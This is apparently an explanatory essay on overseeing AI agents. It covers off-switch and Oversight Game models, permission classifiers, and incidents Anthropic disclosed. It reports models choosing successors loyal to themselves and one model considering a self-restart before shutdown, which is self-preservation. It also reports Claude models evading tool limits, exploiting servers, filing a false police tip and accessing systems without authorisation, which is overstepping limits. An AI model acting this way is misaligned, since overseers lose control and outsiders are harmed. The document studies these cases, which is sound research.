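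Hao and Ho also let each model decide how to set up a more capable successor. In 96% of responses, the original models chose a successor that followed the human operator. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so in 41% to 46% of responses, and in 43% to 48% they made the successor a continuation of themselves. In most of the remaining responses, they had the successor put its predecessor's orders ahead of the operator's.

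The researchers had altered these models for the purpose, and the models only chose among written options, so the results don't show that a released model would build such a successor. The 96% for the original models suggests that, without the extra training, it usually wouldn't. None of the models had tools to carry out its choice. IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an internal OpenAI model with tools that learned its instance was about to shut down and considered arranging its own restart, but dropped the idea.

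## Overseeing an agent that keeps running

An agent that obeys every order to stop is under control only if somebody gives the order when it is needed. That person has to notice a problem, know enough to judge it, and respond in time to prevent damage. They also need a way to correct the agent without ending its task, or they will hesitate to use the switch whenever they need the work finished.

How often an owner checks on an agent can matter more than how reliable the off switch is. Suppose the hotel assistant starts making one unwanted booking a day. An owner with a perfect switch who reads the card statement every 30 days could find 30 bookings. An owner who checks every evening, with a switch that works only half the time, will end up with two on average.

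The International AI Safety Report, an evidence review by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, defines control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. In *active loss of control*, an agent deliberately subverts human command. *Passive loss of control* can happen without anyone intending it, when people rely on the agent too much or its decisions become too complex or too numerous for them to check. The off-switch game is about the active kind, because it models what the agent will choose. Passive loss can happen even with an agent that always waits for the human's decision, if the human approves whatever it proposes.

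### Play or ask, trust or oversee

William Overman and Mohsen Bayati designed *The Oversight Game* with passive loss of control in mind. They leave a trained agent unchanged and add a layer that decides when to involve a human. At each step, the agent proposes an action, and the layer either *plays* (goes ahead) or *asks*. At the same time, the human either *trusts* the agent or *oversees* it.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
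|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The human allows it, replaces it or shuts the agent down |

The human can replace a bad action with a better one and let the task continue, which the original game doesn't allow.

We can recover the off-switch game by limiting play to one step, making the human always oversee, and letting them only allow the action or shut the agent down. Playing is then the same as acting in the off-switch game, and asking is the same as waiting. The off-switch game also lets the agent switch itself off, which has no counterpart here. The agent's motive is different too, since it asks because the designers reward it for asking at the right moments, not because it is uncertain about what the human wants.

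### When the agent's gain can't be the human's loss

The main theorem applies if the game has a *shared potential*. This is a single quantity, Φ, that depends on both players' strategies. Whenever one player alone changes strategy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as Φ does. Each player's value then splits into two parts:

V_agent = Φ + (a part that the agent's own strategy can't affect)

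V_human = Φ + (a part that the human's own strategy can't affect)

Suppose the agent switches from asking to playing at some step and gains by it. The second part of the agent's value hasn't changed, so Φ must have risen. The human's value changes by the same rise in Φ plus any change in its own second part. Overman and Bayati assume that this second part doesn't fall when the agent asks less, which they call the *ask-burden assumption*. Under this assumption, any extra autonomy that benefits the agent leaves the human at least as well off.

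We can see how much the shared potential assumes by going round the four cells of the table. The agent switches from play to ask, the human from trust to oversee, the agent back to play, and the human back to trust. Both are now back where they started, so the changes in Φ must add up to zero. If asking carries a penalty only for the agent, and overseeing only for the human, those penalties cancel out. This leaves the agent's view of how much better the proposed action is than the human's correction, minus the human's view of it. So in a single round, the game has a shared potential exactly when these two views match.

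Even when the hotel assistant and its owner agree on what a booking is worth, the assistant can go ahead with one the owner would have replaced. Suppose both think a booking is worth 1 less than the one the owner would substitute. The owner always oversees and doesn't mind questions, but the developer has given the assistant a penalty of 2 for each question. The assistant loses 2 by asking and only 1 by booking, so it books without asking, and the owner loses 1. The ask-burden assumption rules this case out.

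The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players identical rewards, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the theorem is then straightforward. They also offer a version with different rewards, in which the only correction is shutdown and the human values the agent's action at least as much as the agent does. By the four-cell test, a single round of this version has a shared potential only if the two values are equal. The theorem's conclusion still holds in this version, but for the simpler reason that whenever the agent thinks an action is worth taking, the human does too. People need a switch mainly for the opposite case, in which the agent overrates its own plan.

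In defence of the approach, the agreement has to hold only for the added layer, even if the trained agent underneath has poor goals, and designers choose that layer's reward. But they can't choose the human's reward, and small differences add up over many steps. If each player's reward contains a private element of at most κ per step, the agent can benefit from switching to playing while lowering the human's value by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 40.

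### The least oversight that keeps people safe

For a stronger result, Overman and Bayati give both players the same reward, which penalizes each unsafe action that goes ahead, each question the agent asks, and each time the human oversees. Designers need a list of unsafe actions but don't have to know the trained agent's goals. If the players can avoid unsafe actions altogether, at least one pair of strategies does so with the least possible oversight. Neither player can improve on that pair by changing strategy alone without risking an unsafe action.

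Most of this follows from the definitions, and it leaves open whether the players will find the safe pair. The gridworld experiment described below uses penalties of 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. At a step where the proposed action is unsafe and the human would correct it, both players receive:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
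| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The best outcome by far is for the agent to ask and the human to oversee. But it is also stable for the agent to play (act without asking) and the human to trust (not oversee). If the human isn't overseeing, asking only adds a penalty for the agent, and if the agent never asks, overseeing only adds a penalty for the human. The learning method Overman and Bayati use is guaranteed to reach a stable pair, but it could be either of these, and the worse one is a good description of passive loss of control.

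With these numbers the trap is easy to avoid, because the agent does better by asking as long as the human oversees more than one time in 500. The threshold rises when attention carries a larger penalty, and in their second experiment it is about one time in ten. The paid testers in Anthropic's study blocked only about 5% of dangerous commands late in a long session, so an agent with the second experiment's rewards would do better not to ask them.

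Discounting can make a penalty too weak to prevent harm that arrives late, such as a gradual erosion of control. Overman and Bayati give a formula for a penalty large enough to make the best strategies safe, but their proof counts a violation in full no matter when it happens. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 50 that is 600 steps away counts for only about 0.12. If the players could prevent that violation only by asking and overseeing now, which would lower their payoff by 0.2, they would let it happen.

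### The lava grid and the smart lock

The first experiment uses a 10-by-12 gridworld. Overman and Bayati trained an agent to reach a goal along dirt corridors, then froze it and put lava across the corridors in three places. They deliberately made the human's corrections poor. Each correction was a random move that avoided the lava, chosen without knowing where the goal was.

At first, about 15% of runs ended in a violation. The rate fell to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the share of steps at which the players asked and oversaw fell from about 50% to 28.2%. In a variant where the penalty for overseeing was ten times the penalty for asking, the agent asked at about 40% of steps and the human oversaw at about 32%, again with no violations. So a human who can recognise immediate danger can help an agent that is better at the task. But the players learned this by trial and error over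 as many as 160,000 runs, with lava already on the map, and the early violations would have been real outside a simulation.

The second experiment uses 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants use tools such as email and payment services. Claude Opus 4.5 turned each scenario into about ten steps, two of them risky on average. One copy of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters played the agent, and another played the human. The two copies were trained separately on 114 scenarios, and the other 30 were used for testing.

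In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock from 8 p.m. The assistant might let in the wrong people, and the user hasn't said when access should end. Without oversight, the chance of a violation is 80% when the assistant decides who gets access and 75% when it decides when access ends. Each violation carries a penalty of 40, asking and overseeing carry penalties of 3 each, and finishing the task earns 30.

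| Strategy | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Never ask or oversee | −32 |
| Ask and oversee at every step | About −18 |
| Ask and oversee only at the two risky steps | 10.5 to 12.6 |

(Overman and Bayati give about 21 for the last row. They seem to have counted the penalties for only one of the two risky steps and left out the 30% chance that the human halts the task at the first one. The ranking is the same either way.)

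Across ten training runs, the average test reward rose from about −20 to 8.4. At risky steps, the agent asked more than 99% of the time and the human oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%, although in one run the agent asked at 19.3% of them. Overman and Bayati call these the ten "successful" runs and don't say whether any others failed.

Before training, the models already asked and oversaw at about 85% of risky steps and 40% to 50% of safe ones, so they mostly learned when not to ask or oversee. That is useful, but the scenario descriptions made much of the risk explicit. In the smart-lock case, for example, the description of the second risky step points out that the user gave no end time. Whenever the agent asked and the human oversaw, the next step was also always safe, so the 99% figures measure coordination, not whether a human would judge correctly.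 Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people for later work.

### A human who cannot interrupt

In the top row of the outcome table, the action goes ahead whether or not the human is overseeing, so a human who sees the agent walking towards the lava cannot stop it unless the agent asks. Like the off-switch game, *The Oversight Game* leaves out interruption, which is the main purpose of an off switch.

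Overman and Bayati do this deliberately. They want to isolate what makes an agent defer, and they have in mind settings where forcing it to stop would be too expensive or impossible. A program that trades shares in milliseconds might be one. For agents that people can stop, the omission makes the model look worse than it needs to. If an overseeing human could interrupt the playing agent in time with probability *r*, the top right cell of the lava table would become

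−50 × (1 − r) − 0.1

With *r* = 0.9 this is −5.1. Asking is still better for both players, at −0.2, but the human now has a reason to watch an agent that never asks. The bad pair stops being stable once *r* exceeds 0.002, so even an unreliable interrupt is enough to move the players out of it.

Letting the human hear the question before choosing would also work. In the game both players choose at the same time, so the agent's question can't prompt the human to look, and the human must already have decided to. If the human chose after the agent asked, they would oversee at the lava step, and the agent would ask because it could expect an answer.

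### How people supervise coding agents

Coding agents give users both kinds of control, since users can answer permission requests and interrupt the agent. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of its agent Claude Code, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. According to Blockchain News, that share passes 40% by the time users have had 750 sessions, and the share of turns they interrupt rises from about 5% to 9%.

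The shift from approving each action to interrupting may be smaller than these figures suggest. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so part of the trend may reflect users changing a setting to suit their preferences. This caveat appears in the study's text, as reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). An agent that doesn't stop for approval can also do more in each turn, so interruptions per action may not have risen. The figures also don't show how many of the turns without an interruption needed one.

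By Anthropic's count in August 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

In the same month, Anthropic made an automated check the default on most of its plans. A classifier examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The check can override actions the agent takes without asking. *The Oversight Game* has no such override. The check also acts quickly, which mattered in one case inside the company where a person watching would have had little time to react. It stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress.

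The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers had mostly approved, and it didn't get worse as sessions went on. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users could explain part of that gap. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

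Even with an 89% success rate at blocking dangerous commands, misses add up when an agent keeps running. If misses were independent, an agent that tried ten dangerous commands would get at least one through about 69% of the time. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, which would lower the figure to about 30% if the ten attempts were consecutive, not counting any commands the user then approved.

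After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job, so the check corrects it without ending the task. Anthropic uses a stricter rule to contain models in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape the test environment or unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Ending the task loses some work but prevents the model from trying another route.

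### The false police tip

Other routes were the problem in many of the cases that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
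- using URL-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency. It calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete its task as given.

In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form as someone who might have information. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.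 CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's notice to 7 October, 81 days later.

A better off switch would not have helped here, because nobody had ordered the model to stop and it had submitted the form long before anyone raised the alarm. In the terms of *The Oversight Game*, the agent chose "play" and the human chose "trust". The instructions left the model to decide which pages were suitable for practice, much as the party host left out an end time. A rule to ask before submitting any form might have prevented the tip, but somebody would have had to think of it beforehand.

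The October cases are hard to sort into active and passive loss of control. A model that evades the limits of its own tool resembles the active kind because it defeats a restriction somebody set, even if it does so only to finish its work. The delay in the police case is passive loss of control.

Asking permission would have helped less in an earlier group of incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Human vigilance is useful only when the human has accurate information. If a model had asked to attack a server, a tester who also believed that the models had no internet access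 would probably have said yes.

One of those incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident because it overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. One person reading a transcript a minute would need about 4,000 working years to finish. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious, but it could find only problems that Claude recognised.
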